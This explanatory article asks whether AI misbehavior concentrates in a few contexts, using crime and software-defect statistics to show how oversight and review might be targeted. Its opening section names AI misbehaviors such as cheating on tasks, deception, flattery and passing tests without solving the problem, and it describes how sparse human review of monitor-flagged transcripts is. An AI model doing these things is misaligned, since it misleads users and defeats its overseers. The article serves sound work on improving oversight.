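# Whether AI misbehavior concentrates in few contexts, and how to target oversight

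## What it means for failures to be concentrated

Failures are concentrated when they tend to occur in a small part of a system, such as a few files in a program or a few stretches of road. A popular rule of thumb, the 80/20 rule or Pareto principle, is that 80% of failures occur in 20% of places. *Are 20% of Files Responsible for 80% of Defects?* (Walkinshaw and Minku, 2018) found roughly this pattern across 100 software projects, provided that a repair touching several files counts as several defects. Whether AI misbehavior follows the same pattern is a newer question. Misbehavior here means an output or action that breaks the developer's rules or goes against the user's evident wishes, such as cheating on a task, deceiving, flattering or giving harmful help.

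Whether failures are concentrated matters because people can read almost none of what AI systems do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read about 50. The monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, so people read about one transcript in a million, or fewer. The paper puts the share of OpenAI's internal coding runs that went on to further review at between 0.001% and 0.01%. Testing before release cannot close this gap because, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out, developers build agents for open-ended use. Nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance, and thorough tests of multi-step behavior cost more than most deployers can afford.

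If most incidents occurred in a few contexts that could be identified in advance, reviewing fifty transcripts a week from those contexts might be quite effective. Red-teamers, who deliberately test a system to find misbehavior, could start there, as could the people and models that monitor the system in use. But if the incidents are scattered, or the contexts where they occur change from month to month, a targeted search does no better than a random one and leaves all other contexts unmonitored.

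### Contexts, incidents and exposure

A context is any grouping of an AI system's use: a task, a user, a topic, a kind of input or a deployment setting. An incident is one recorded occurrence of misbehavior. The choice of grouping matters because the same 500 incidents may be concentrated among a few users but spread evenly across topics. Some monitoring tools rely mainly on comparing groups. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a tool that looks for behaviors far more common in one group of agent runs than in the others. A person then decides whether those behaviors are harmful.

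Software engineers separate faults from failures. *The vital few and trivial many* (Illes-Seifert and Paech, 2009) defines a fault as a flaw in a component, and a failure as the observable departure from expected behavior that the flaw may cause when the program runs. A single fault can cause thousands of failures if it is in a popular feature, or none if nobody runs the code. A language model usually has no faulty line of code to identify, so a count of its incidents is a count of failures. The nearest thing to a fault is a persistent weakness in some context, such as a coding task whose tests a model can pass without solving the problem.

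The number of failures in a context depends on its exposure, meaning how much use it gets or how many chances to misbehave it offers. Suppose a company's staff send an AI assistant 10,000 messages in a month, with 100 incidents among them. One user sent 4,000 of the messages and has 40 of the incidents. That user accounts for 40% of the incidents but also 40% of the messages, so their incident rate is 1%, the same as the company average. A reviewer who reads only this user's messages will therefore find, on average, no more incidents per message than one who draws messages at random from the whole company.

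Size can also explain why defects are concentrated in software. In one release of Ant, a tool for building Java programs, Illes-Seifert and Paech found 80% of the defects in 25% of the files, but those files contained 89% of the code. The remaining files had about twice as many defects per line. In a release of Jmol, a program for viewing molecules, the files with 80% of the defects contained only 17% of the code, so size alone doesn't explain the concentration there.

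A context's share of all incidents is still useful for deciding what to repair. If one repair fixes a whole context and every repair takes the same effort, repairing the context with the most incidents does the most good, whatever its incident rate. Review takes more effort with every transcript read, so the rate is the better guide to which contexts to review.

### Drawing and reading a concentration curve

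Much of the careful work on measuring concentration comes from criminology, which also studies rare events scattered over many places. A concentration curve plots the cumulative share of incidents against the cumulative share of contexts, with contexts sorted from most incidents to fewest. Economists call this a Lorenz curve, though they usually sort from fewest to most, and software engineers call it an Alberg diagram.

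*More Places than Crimes* (Bernasco and Steenbeek, 2016) uses the example of an invented town with 100 crimes in ten places. The counts are 22, 18, 17, 12, 11, 8, 6, 3, 2 and 1. The worst place has 22% of the crime, the worst two have 40%, and the worst five have 80%. The curve plots these shares for every number of places, so nobody has to choose a cutoff. If every place had ten crimes, the curve would be a straight diagonal. It bows further above the diagonal as the counts become more uneven.

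The Gini coefficient reduces the curve to a single number, the area between the curve and the diagonal divided by the whole area above the diagonal. It runs from 0, for a perfectly even spread, to 1, when one place out of very many has everything. To compute it, rank the n places from fewest crimes (rank 1) to most (rank n), multiply each place's share of the crime, yᵢ, by its rank i, and add up the products:

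G = (1/n) × (2 Σ i·yᵢ − n − 1)

For the ten places the sum comes to 7.46, so G = (14.92 − 11)/10 = 0.392.

### Why a steep curve can mean nothing

Suppose that 1,000 tasks are all equally risky and get equal use, and that 200 incidents fall on them at random. Each task expects λ = 200/1,000 = 0.2 incidents. The Poisson distribution, the standard description of rare events that occur independently, gives the probability that a task has exactly y of them:

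P(y) = λ^y · e^(−λ) / y!

With λ = 0.2, the probability that a task has no incidents is e^(−0.2), or 0.819. About 819 of the 1,000 tasks therefore have none. Of the other 181, about 164 have one incident, 16 have two, and one has three. The 17 tasks with more than one incident account for about 35 incidents. Reaching 80% of all incidents, or 160, takes about 125 more tasks with one incident each, for a total of roughly 140 tasks, or 14% of the total.

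So "14% of tasks account for 80% of misbehavior" would be true of a system in which no task is worse than another. The Gini coefficient of these counts is 0.83, more than double the figure for the ten places above.

Prieto Curiel (2019), in *Is crime concentrated or are we simply using the wrong metrics?*, ran the same experiment on 10,000 simulated populations in which everyone faced an equal risk of crime. When each person suffered an average of one crime a year, 37% suffered none. As crime became rarer, the share suffered by the worst-hit tenth of people rose to 100% and the Gini coefficient also rose, although everyone's risk remained equal. By these measures, a rare kind of misbehavior will more or less automatically look more concentrated than a common one. If the most serious AI incidents are also the rarest, these measures will exaggerate their concentration the most.

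Events scattered at random can look concentrated even when there are thousands of them. In *Re-Examining the Law of Crime Concentration*, Chalfin, Kaplan and Cuellar (2020) scattered crimes at random over 1,000 street segments. Half the crimes fell on 2.4% of the segments when there were 50 crimes, 20% when there were 1,000, and 37% when there were 10,000. The share reached about half only at around a million crimes. To correct for this, they subtract the share of streets that actually holds a given portion of crime from the share expected by chance. If a random scatter would put a quarter of the crimes on 10% of the streets, and 4% of the streets actually hold that quarter, the excess over chance is six percentage points.

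A fair benchmark must also account for how often people run each task. If they run one task ten times as often as another, random scatter should produce ten times as many incidents on it.

### When contexts really do differ

The usual model for real differences between contexts gives each context its own Poisson rate and assumes that the rates follow a gamma distribution, which covers positive values and can cluster around its average or have a long tail. The counts then follow a negative binomial distribution, which has variance μ + μ²/k, compared with μ for a Poisson count with the same mean μ. A small k means the rates are very unequal. As k grows, the rates become more alike and the model approaches the Poisson. The model can also account for exposure. *Inferring hidden potentials in analytical regions* (2020), a study of where crime suspects live in Medellín, models the count for each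 region as Poisson with mean E × η, where E is the count expected from exposure alone and η, the region's relative risk, follows a gamma distribution.

The table below compares the 1,000 equally risky tasks with 1,000 tasks whose risks differ widely (k = 0.2). Both sets have 200 incidents, and every task is used equally often. The figures are expected values.

| | Equal risk | Unequal risk |
|---|---|---|
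| Tasks with no incident | 819 | 871 |
| Tasks with exactly one | 164 | 87 |
| Tasks with two or more | 17 | 42 |
| Share of tasks holding 80% of incidents | 14% | 9% |
| Share of tasks holding 80% of the underlying risk | 80% | 17% |
| Gini coefficient of the counts | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Gini coefficient of the underlying risk | 0 | 0.80 |

One system has no weak spots and the other has severe ones, even though their curves would look similar, at 14% against 9%, and their Gini coefficients are close. The difference shows in the number of tasks with repeated incidents. In the system with weak spots, 42 tasks had two or more incidents, while chance alone would produce about 17, give or take four.

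Bernasco and Steenbeek offer a quick correction for sparse data. Five crimes cannot spread evenly over ten places, so they compare the curve with the most even spread attainable instead of with the diagonal. When there are c crimes and a larger number n of places, the corrected coefficient is

G′ = (n/c) × (G − 1) + 1

In The Hague, which has 14,375 street segments, the ordinary coefficient was 0.73 for 37,121 break-ins and 0.86 for 7,135 assaults, so assault looked clearly more concentrated. The correction lowers the assault coefficient to 0.72, which removes the difference.

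This improvement is imperfect, because the most even spread possible is still more even than a random one. For the table's equally risky tasks, the formula gives 0.17 when the true value is 0, and for the unequal tasks it gives 0.53 when the true value is 0.80. The result also still varies with the amount of data. *The impact of strict measures as a result of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of demand for the police in Antwerp, reports corrected values from 0.36 to 0.88 for different phases of the pandemic period, with higher values where there were more incidents.

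It is better to estimate the underlying rates and draw the curve for those. In *Reducing bias in estimates for the law of crime concentration*, Mohler, Brantingham and colleagues fit a negative binomial to the counts to estimate k, then compute the curve of the gamma distribution that k implies. In their simulation of 1,000 cells, the riskiest 5% had about 22% of the risk. Estimates from raw counts were near 100% when there were few events and came close to the true share only after several thousand, while estimates from the fitted model were close after a few hundred.

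Their real-world example is harder to accept. For Chicago homicides, they report that the worst 5% of grid cells held about 35% of a typical year's cases by raw count and about 15% by the model. But 5% of their 6,524 cells is 326 cells, and the city averaged about 520 homicides a year. Even if every homicide fell in a different cell, the top 5% would hold at least 60% by raw count. Correcting the raw share downward is sound, but the reported percentages are probably wrong.

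The method also has a known weakness, because it assumes that one event does not set off another. When Mohler and colleagues simulated crimes that trigger quick repeats, the method estimated after 2,500 events that the top 5% of cells held 52% of the risk, when the true share was 22%. Removing the triggered events first brought the estimate down to 29%. Logs of AI use probably contain many such bursts, since a user who keeps retrying one forbidden request can produce thirty logged incidents from what is really one. *A measure of the concentration of rare events* presents a different model, which sorts places into a few risk levels. In Prieto Curiel's simulations, this measure came closest to showing no concentration where there was none.

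### Regression to the mean, and how to guard against it

Contexts rank highest for failures partly because they are risky and partly because of bad luck. The bad luck does not carry over, so their failure counts tend to fall in the next period even if nobody intervenes. This effect is called regression to the mean.

Road-safety engineers constantly encounter regression to the mean. The appendix *Illustrating Regression to the Mean* lists crash counts for nearly 13,000 California road segments over two successive three-year periods. All the crashes in the first period happened on 8% of the segments, but those segments had only 42% of the crashes in the second. The other 58% happened on segments that had no crashes in the first period. Still, 42% is about five times an even share for 8% of the segments, so the first-period counts reflected a real difference in risk but greatly exaggerated it.

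The negative binomial model predicts the size of the drop. If use stays the same, a task with y incidents in one period should average (y + k)/(1 + k/μ) in the next. For the unequal tasks in the table, that is 1.1 incidents for a task that had two and 0.1 for a task that had none. The worst 9% of those tasks, which had 80% of the incidents in the first period, would have about 44% in the second. Among the equally risky tasks, the worst 14% would fall from 80% of the incidents to 14%, the same as their share of the tasks.

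The fall also makes ineffective fixes look successful. Suppose a safety team picks the worst 140 of the equally risky tasks, which had 160 incidents between them, and retrains the model on those tasks with no effect. Those tasks should still produce only about 28 incidents in the next period, so the team would report a reduction of more than 80%.

The remedy is a split-half test, which ranks the contexts on one half of the data and then measures how many incidents the top-ranked contexts hold in the other half. A context that ranks high only by chance in the first half is not expected to hold extra incidents in the second. *Measuring Crime Concentration across Cities of Varying Sizes* (Hipp and Kim, 2016) applied this approach to street segments in up to 42 southern Californian cities. The top 5% of segments held 94.3% of aggravated assaults in the average city when they were ranked and measured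 on the same year, but 29.3% when they were ranked on the previous year. Ranking on all years pooled, including the year under test, gave 66.8%, which shows how much even partial overlap between the ranking and test data can inflate the result.

How the data are split determines what is being tested. Comparing random halves of the same month tests whether some contexts are truly riskier than others. Comparing an earlier half with a later one also tests persistence, meaning whether the worst contexts in one period or test are still the worst in the next. Chalfin and colleagues object to year-on-year comparisons as a measure of concentration because they combine the two. If a large shop moves across town and its shoplifters follow, crime stays as concentrated as before, but last year's ranking no longer shows where it occurs. They grant that this comparison is close to ideal for deciding where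 to look next month, since there is no use in watching a place the hot spot has left. They also caution about ties. When incidents are rare, fewer than 5% of contexts may have any, and the software then fills the rest of the top 5% with contexts without incidents, in whatever order the file lists them. The analyst should break such ties at random.

### Three questions for any claim of concentration

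1. Is the clustering more than chance and exposure would produce? To answer this one needs the number of incidents, the number of contexts and some measure of how much use each context got. A bare "80% in 20%" cannot settle it.

2. Does the clustering persist? The test is a ranking made on one set of data and scored on another, preferably later, set. For AI systems a new model version is a harder test than a new month, because retraining may remove old weak spots and create others.

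3. Does acting on it help? Reviewers who concentrate on the supposed trouble spots should find more incidents per transcript than reviewers who spend the same effort at random, and a repair should beat the drop that regression to the mean would bring anyway. That takes a comparison group, meaning similar contexts that nobody treated.

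## Faults in telephone software and two replications

The most thoroughly repeated test of the 80/20 rule comes from software that runs telephone networks. *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system* (Fenton and Ohlsson, 2000) counted the faults in two releases of a telephone switching system. *A replicated quantitative analysis of fault distributions in complex software systems* (Andersson and Runeson, 2007) repeated the analysis on three projects for consumer products. *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems* (Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić, 2013) repeated it on five releases of the software for a mobile switching center, which handles calls in a 3G network. All the data came from one company, Ericsson.

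The studies divide each program into modules, self-contained pieces that range from under 1,000 to over 90,000 lines of code. Ericsson ran function tests and system tests on its modules, then site tests in a network, before putting them into live operation. The studies classify faults found in function and system tests as pre-release and all later ones as post-release. They exclude duplicate reports, so each fault counts once, no matter how many failures it caused. The researchers drew a concentration curve for each project to find the share of faults in the 10% or 20% of modules with the most faults.

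### Concentration before release

The last column of the table compares faults per line of code in the worst 20% of modules with faults per line in the other 80%. It can be calculated from the two columns before it.

| System | Modules | Faults | Pre-release faults in worst 20% of modules | Code in those modules | Faults per line, compared with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching system, release 1 | 140 | 1,669 | 60% | 30% | 3.5 times |
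| Switching system, release 2 | 246 | 3,646 | about 60% | – | – |
| Consumer products, project 1 | 45 | 1,558 | 63% | 38% | 2.8 times |
| Consumer products, project 2 | 90 | 4,045 | 70% | 25% | 7 times |
| Consumer products, project 3 | 90 | 2,419 | 70% | 39% | 3.6 times |
| Mobile switching, release 1 | 302 | 5,369 | 67% | 32% | 4.3 times |
| Mobile switching, release 2 | 179 | 3,563 | 66% | 28% | 5 times |
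| Mobile switching, release 3 | 216 | 4,025 | 78% | 23% | 12 times |
| Mobile switching, release 4 | 71 | 1,523 | 63% | 26% | 4.8 times |
| Mobile switching, release 5 | 71 | 4,037 | 80% | 23% | 13 times |

Chance cannot account for these figures. The first release of the switching system had about 11 pre-release faults per module. If those faults had been spread at random across 140 equally fault-prone modules, the worst 20% would have held about 28% of them, less than half of what Fenton and Ohlsson found. The amount of code cannot account for the figures either, since the worst modules had at least 2.8 times as many faults per line as the others.

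Only one of the ten data sets had at least 80% of its defects in 20% of its modules. Boehm and Basili (2001) report in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* that, across many earlier studies, 20% of modules contained 60% to 90% of the defects, with a median of about 80%. Telephone software falls in the lower part of that range. *Predicting fault-prone software modules in telephone switches*, an older study of 130 modules that introduced the Alberg diagram, also found 60%.

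The pattern appears early in development. In *A quantitative analysis of the unit verification perspective on fault distributions*, Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić studied faults in four releases of telephone exchange software during code inspection and unit testing, before function tests begin, and found much the same distribution.

### Whether bad modules stay bad

Modules with many faults in one test phase mostly had many in the next. The correlation between a module's faults in function tests and its faults in system tests was between 0.82 and 0.96 in the mobile switching software, and between 0.68 and 0.84 in the consumer products. The link was weaker in the original study's switching system. The tenth of its modules with the most system-test faults held 38% of those faults in one release and 46% in the other, but only 17% and 24% of the function-test faults. Those shares are still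 about twice the 10% expected if faults were spread evenly, so function-test faults somewhat predicted system-test faults there too.

The studies disagree about what happened after release, and the next table gives the figures. The number of faults per module is an estimate from the published fault totals and densities.

| System | Post-release faults per module | Post-release faults in worst 10% of modules | Pre-release faults in modules with no post-release faults | Correlation, pre-release with post-release |
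|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching system, release 1 | 0.5 | 100% | 93% | – |
| Switching system, release 2 | 1.4 | 80% | 77% | – |
| Consumer products, project 1 | 1.1 | 63% | 36% | – |
| Consumer products, project 2 | 1.8 | 74% | 29% | – |
| Consumer products, project 3 | 2.8 | 59% | 13% | – |
| Mobile switching, release 1 | 1.4 | 62% | 26% | 0.27 |
| Mobile switching, release 2 | 5.9 | 39% | 10% | 0.56 |
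| Mobile switching, release 3 | 7.1 | 40% | 3% | 0.67 |
| Mobile switching, release 4 | 1.7 | 55% | 25% | 0.70 |
| Mobile switching, release 5 | 11 | 53% | 2% | 0.88 |

Post-release faults were concentrated in every project, and most of all in the original study. Galinac Grbac and colleagues suggest that faults from live operation may be concentrated in even fewer modules than faults from site tests. The original study covered a full year of operation, Andersson and Runeson covered the first months, and the mobile switching data included only site tests. The rarity of faults also explains part of the difference. Chance alone would put about 40% of faults in the worst 10% of modules if there were half a fault per module on average, but only about 15% if there were eleven. The original study's figures of 80% and 100% are still far above chance.

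In the mobile switching software, modules with 22% to 43% of the code contained 80% of the post-release faults, but in three of the five releases, covering every post-release fault took at least 88% of the code. An inspector who read only the worst modules would have caught most of these faults but missed the rest, which were spread thinly across nearly all the remaining code.

The main disagreement is over whether pre-release faults predict post-release ones. In the first release of the switching system, 93% of the pre-release faults were in modules that showed no faults after release. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software Metrics and Risk*, take this as strong evidence that the relationship is nearly reversed, so that modules with very many faults before release tend to have very few afterwards, and the worst modules after release are those that looked clean before it.

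The 93% looks more like a sign of no relationship between faults before and after release than of a reversed one. All the post-release faults in that release were in 10% of the modules, so at least 90% of modules had none. If faults before and after release were unrelated, we would expect those 90% of modules to hold about 90% of the pre-release faults, which is close to the 93% they held.

The low figures from the replications also need careful interpretation, because they depend on how common post-release faults were. When a release has eleven post-release faults per module, almost every module will have at least one, so the clean modules are bound to hold few pre-release faults. Within each replication, the clean modules' share of pre-release faults falls steadily as post-release faults become more common. A fair comparison uses projects with similar numbers of post-release faults per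 module. Four projects in the replications had between 1.1 and 1.8, and their clean modules held 25% to 36% of the pre-release faults. The second release of the original switching system had 1.4, and its clean modules held 77%. So the original system did behave differently, though by less than a comparison of 93% with 2% suggests.

The correlations for mobile switching also vary a great deal, even within five releases of one company's product. At a correlation of 0.27, a module's pre-release fault count explains about 7% of the variation in post-release counts, and at 0.88 it explains about 77%.

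### Uneven testing as an explanation

Fenton and Neil explain the original result by arguing that the modules with many faults before release and few after it happened to be very well tested. They add that a module nobody runs will reveal no faults, however many it contains.

Suppose two modules have 40 faults each. Testers check one thoroughly and find 36, but check the other quickly and find eight. Before release, the first module looks more than four times as faulty as the second. After release, the ranking reverses, because the first has four faults left to find and the second has 32. If testers had found half the faults in every module, the modules with the most faults before release would also have had the most after it.

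To show how such a model would work, Fenton and Neil built a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect, with a table of probabilities for each variable. When they entered a module with fewer than ten faults before release and 30 to 40 afterwards, the network calculated that the module had probably been tested very little and used very heavily. The example illustrates the explanation but doesn't test it, because the probabilities came partly from expert judgment. Neither the original study nor the first replication had data on testing effort, and Galinac Grbac and colleagues left the question to future work.

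Some direct evidence comes from another project, which Wu and others studied and Galinac Grbac and colleagues describe. In that project, the 38% of modules that looked sound in testing produced 94% of the faults in the field. The pattern did not recur in the team's next project, although the developers, languages and tools were the same. Wu's group traced the difference to how much review and testing each project had received.

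Evidence from IBM supports the idea that faults persist in the same modules. *"Tail Splitting" to Predict Failing Software Modules* (Chillarege and Santhanam, 2006) followed 1,565 modules of an operating system for 30 months after release. All of them had shown at least one serious defect during testing, which the study divided into three phases. Of the modules with defects in only one phase, about 24% later failed in customers' hands. Of the 19 with defects in all three phases, 74% did. The failure rate was usually above 50% for modules with defects in two phases, but it was only 10% for 82 modules with defects in only the first and last phases. The study gives no failure rate for modules that passed every phase, so it can't show how much more often the modules with defects failed.

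Failures under several kinds of test are better evidence that a module is weak than a high total from a single phase, since one burst of intensive testing could have produced that total. The same applies to records of AI misbehavior. A context can top the list because the model behaves badly there or because reviewers looked hardest there. Readers can't tell which from the number of incidents unless someone also recorded how much effort went into reviewing each context.

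### Module size is a poor guide

Module size was a poor substitute for fault records in deciding where to look. In the mobile switching software, the correlation between lines of code and total faults ran from 0.06 to 0.37. In the consumer products it was 0.05, 0.38 and 0.62. Size therefore explained at most about 40% of the variation in faults, and usually much less. Fenton and Neil report that more elaborate measures of complexity, such as the number of independent paths through a module, did no better in the original system. Those measures correlate so closely with size that they add little to it.

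Small modules often appeared to have more faults per line than large ones. In the first mobile switching release, modules under 5,000 lines had 3.4 faults per thousand lines, and those over 20,000 lines had about 1. Some of that gap probably exists because the researchers left out modules with no reported faults, and small modules are more likely to have none. Each small module that remained had at least one fault in very few lines, which raised the average for small modules.

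### What the samples leave out

The ten data sets from three studies provide less independent confirmation than they appear to, because the five mobile switching releases are versions of one product and Runeson worked on both replications. Galinac Grbac and colleagues didn't have the original study's raw data, so they compared results by vote counting, tallying the data sets for and against each hypothesis. This method gives a release with 71 modules the same weight as one with 302, and a weak effect the same weight as a strong one.

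They also removed two modules from the fourth mobile switching release as outliers. Both had far more faults in one test phase than in the others, and more than other modules had. Such modules are evidence against persistence, so removing them probably raised that release's correlation, which was 0.70 without them. It may also have made the faults look slightly less concentrated.

Omitting fault-free modules matters more. It makes faults look more evenly spread than they are. Fenton and Ohlsson sampled new or modified modules at random, whether or not they had faults. The mobile switching study kept only new or modified modules with reported faults, in a product of more than 1,000 modules. If a fraction f of all modules is fault-free, the worst 20% of the faulty modules are only 20% × (1 − f) of all modules. Boehm and Basili estimate that about half of modules are defect-free. If that held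 here, "67% of faults in 20% of modules" would become 67% in 10%.

The Gini coefficient changes in a similarly predictable way. If it is G for the faulty modules alone, then for all modules it is

G′ = f + (1 − f) × G

Chillarege and Santhanam published enough detail to work through a real case. The operating system they studied had more than 13,000 modules, of which 1,565 had 2,791 serious defects between them. The table uses 13,000 as the total and also shows what we would expect by chance if every module were equally risky.

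| | Faulty modules only | All modules | All modules, by chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modules counted | 1,565 | 13,000 | 13,000 |
| Share of modules holding 80% of defects | 64% | 8% | 15% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Modules with three or more defects | 276 | 276 | 18 |

The same defects can thus look thinly spread or extremely concentrated, depending on which modules the analyst counts. Most of the jump from 0.34 to 0.92 is meaningless, since scattering the defects at random over 13,000 modules would give 0.82. The 276 modules with three or more defects are better evidence of real weak spots, since that is about fifteen times the number expected by chance.

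Even that comparison ignores that some of the 13,000 modules were more exposed to new defects than others. The release added or changed half a million lines in a program of several tens of millions, so most of the code was unchanged and had little chance of acquiring new defects. The fairest curve for deciding what to test would cover only the changed modules, including those with no defects, but none of the mobile switching figures provide it. An AI company that logs only the contexts where a monitor raised an alarm will have the same problem, because it also needs to know how many contexts were in use without an alarm.

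### Open-source projects

*Replication of Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions on Open Source Software System* (Vranković and Galinac Grbac, 2018) repeated the analysis outside Ericsson, on 12 releases each of two open-source projects from Eclipse, a set of programming tools. The results agreed with the earlier studies except in how fault densities before release compared with those after it. Galinac Grbac and colleagues review other work on Eclipse that found a correlation of 0.91 between a file's pre-release and post-release defects, stronger than any in the telephone data.

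Walkinshaw and Minku surveyed 100 projects, a much broader sample, but their 80/20 result depends on how they counted defects. They counted a repair to several files as several defects, and most repairs changed several files. In a typical fix involving a file from the most-fixed 20%, fewer than half of the changed files were in that group. When they included every file involved in those fixes, they needed 32% of a project's files at the median to account for 80% of the fixes, and 47% or more in a quarter of the projects.

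The telephone data have the same weakness. Ericsson issued a separate trouble report for each location that needed repair, so one problem across five modules counted as five faults. Walkinshaw and Minku suspect that developers must adjust many frequently fixed files whenever they repair something elsewhere, because much of the program depends on those files, and that the files themselves are not especially defective. If so, inspecting them closely would find fewer mistakes than expected from the fix counts. Walkinshaw and Minku haven't tested this idea. They also identified fixes by searching developers' notes for words such as "bug" and "fix", which misses repairs that nobody labeled.

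As in the telephone software, size was a weak guide, with an average correlation of 0.4 between lines of code and number of fixes. The number of times developers had changed a file correlated more strongly with fixes, at 0.6. Part of that correlation is automatic, because every fix counts as a change.

### The few faults that users meet

All of these studies weight faults equally, but users encounter some faults more often than others. In 1984 Ed Adams published a study of failure reports for nine widely used IBM products, tracing each failure to its origin. *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) reprints his data, with faults grouped by how long a user would wait, on average, to see each one cause a failure.

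| Average years of use before the fault causes a failure | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,580 or 5,000 | 61.6% | 2.9% |
| 158 or 500 | 29.3% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 or 50 | 7.7% | 31.0% |
| 1.58 or 5 | 1.4% | 53.7% |

The number of failures a group of faults causes is proportional to its share of all faults divided by the time between each fault's appearances. The most troublesome 0.4% of faults each appeared once in 1.58 years, which gives 0.4/1.58, or about 0.25. The rarest third each appeared once in 5,000 years, which gives 33.4/5,000, or about 0.007. The most troublesome faults therefore caused nearly forty times as many failures as the rarest third. The proportions hardly varied across the nine products, and the rarest class made up between 31% and 34% of the faults in each.

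This concentration is much steeper than any in the module counts, and it is of failures, not faults. Inspectors who rank modules by fault count, as the telephone studies do, can therefore end up checking a module whose many faults users almost never encounter. Downtime may be even more concentrated. Boehm and Basili cite an analysis of nine large IBM products in which about 0.3% of defects caused about 90% of the downtime.

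Cobb and Mills conclude that testers should draw their tests at random from the way people actually use a program. They calculate that fixing a fault found this way lengthens the average time between failures 21 times as much as fixing one found by testing every path in the code. They were promoting a development method built on such random tests, and their figure assumes that path-by-path testing is equally likely to find a common fault and a rare one. But their basic argument is sound, because in a random sample of 1,000 failures from use, about 537 would come from the worst 1.4% of faults, and testers wouldn't have to guess in advance where those faults were.

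Only about 29 of the 1,000 failures would come from the rarest 61.6% of faults. If those failures are harmless, testers can leave most of these faults unfixed. But Adams's figures measure how often a fault causes trouble, not how much damage it does, and a rare failure can be the most damaging one. A random sample of use is nearly useless for finding rare, damaging faults, so testers have to search for them deliberately.

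## Predicting which code to inspect at AT&T, Google and Meta

Knowing where past faults were helps inspectors only if it also shows where new ones will be. Defect prediction is the branch of software engineering that tries to predict this, usually by fitting statistical models to a project's history. AT&T, Google and Meta have tried it on their own code. The predictions made no visible difference to how developers worked at Google, but Meta now uses them to help decide which changes to hold back and which to release without human review.

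### Ranking files at AT&T

Prediction-guided inspection takes six steps:

1. Choose a unit to rank, such as a file or a single change to the code.
2. Gather features of each unit, such as its size, its past faults, how recently developers changed it and how many of them worked on it.
3. Fit a model that relates these features to the faults found in earlier releases.
4. Rank the units of the next release by the number of faults the model predicts.
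5. Inspect from the top of the list until time runs out.
6. Later, count how many of that release's faults were in the units at the top.

Ostrand, Weyuker and Bell, in *Using Static Analysis to Determine Where to Focus Dynamic Testing Effort*, ranked the files of a large system at AT&T in this way, so that testers could start with the worst. They used negative binomial regression, which multiplies together the effects of a file's features:

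expected faults = exp(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Each x is a feature, such as the logarithm of the file's length or whether the file is new, and each b is a weight estimated from earlier releases. If the weight for a new file were 0.7, being new would double the expected number of faults, since e^0.7 is about 2. The method needs data from at least two earlier releases. According to *Overview of the Prediction Model*, the method's fundamental assumption is that the properties associated with faulty files in the past will also be associated with them in the next release.

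In 2005 the group reported results for two systems, one with 17 quarterly releases and the other with nine releases over two years. The 20% of files that the model ranked highest contained between 71% and 92% of each release's faults, and 83% on average. In *Do too many cooks spoil the broth?* (2008), Weyuker, Ostrand and Bell adapted the model to a system without regular releases, where the top 20% of files contained 75% of the faults. The research eventually covered 170 releases of nine systems. In *Identifying fault-prone files in large industrial software systems*, Weyuker and Ostrand report that the files ranked as most fault-prone contained most of the faults in every case.

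The files these predictions picked in advance contained at least as large a share of the faults as the worst 20% of telephone modules, which were identified in hindsight. One likely reason is that the AT&T rankings include fault-free files, which half of the telephone figures leave out.

A file's history seems to be a better guide to its faults than its contents are. *Predicting Fault Incidence Using Software Change History*, by Graves, Karr and colleagues, studied a very large, long-lived system and found that measures of how developers had changed a module generally predicted its faults better than measures of the code itself. Measures of the code also change little from one release to the next, so a model that relies on them keeps flagging the same files.

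### The fault cache

*Predicting Faults from Cached History* (Kim, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2007) replaced the regression model with a short list of suspect files that a program updates continuously. The idea comes from computer memory, where a cache holds the data the processor is most likely to need next. The researchers assumed that related faults occur in bursts.

Whenever developers fix a fault, the program checks whether the faulty file was already on the list and counts a hit if it was. If not, the program adds the file and those that developers have most often changed along with it. It also adds new and recently changed files, and makes room by dropping others, such as those that have gone longest without a fault.

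Suppose the list has room for two files and holds A and B. A fault then turns up in C, which counts as a miss. Developers have changed D together with C four times, more often than any other file, so C and D replace A and B. If the next fault is in D, that counts as a hit, even though D has never had a recorded fault.

Kim and colleagues tested the cache on seven open-source projects with more than 200,000 revisions in total. When the cache held 10% of the files, those files contained 73% to 95% of the faults.

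Sadowski, Lewis and colleagues (2011) followed the cache through the history of four open-source projects and found that a few files stayed in it for a very long time, while most left quickly. Even the most frequently fixed files needed more fixes in some periods than in others, so a list drawn up once would have gone out of date.

The hit rate counts hits over a project's whole history, and the list of cached files keeps changing during that time. A 90% hit rate therefore does not mean that an inspector who reads the cached files today will find 90% of the faults. The inspector would have to keep returning to the list. The measure suits automated tests better, because a computer can easily rerun the tests for every file on the list.

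### Counting the cost of reading

Ranking by file also hides how much code there is to read. Suppose a system has 1,000 files, with 100,000 lines of code and 200 faults. A model flags 200 of the files, and these contain 160 of the faults. That is 80% of the faults in 20% of the files, which looks four times as good as picking files at random.

But models tend to flag large files. Suppose these 200 files contain 50,000 lines, half of all the code. Inspectors who read them will find 3.2 faults per thousand lines, compared with 2 if they read code at random, so the model makes them 1.6 times as productive rather than four times. If they have time for only 20,000 lines, they can expect to find about 64 faults with the model and 40 without it.

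The AT&T researchers encountered this trade-off in 2005. When they ranked one system's files by predicted faults per line instead of predicted faults, the top 20% of files contained only 62% of the faults but also much less of the code.

In 2009 Thilo Mende and Rainer Koschke showed how much the choice of score can change the result. They compared five prediction methods with a trivial one that put the longest modules first. The trivial method did surprisingly well on a standard measure of accuracy, which assumes every module takes the same effort to check, but it came last when they accounted for the effort of reading the code.

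Effort-aware scoring corrects for this by changing the horizontal axis of the concentration curve from the share of files to the share of lines read. Inspectors read the code in order of predicted faults per line, and the curve shows what share of the faults they have found at each point. Researchers often compare models at a budget of 20% of the lines. Mende and Koschke also proposed a measure that uses the whole curve:

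P_opt = 1 − (area under the ideal curve − area under the model's curve)

The ideal curve comes from ranking files by their true number of faults per line, so a model that finds this order scores 1.

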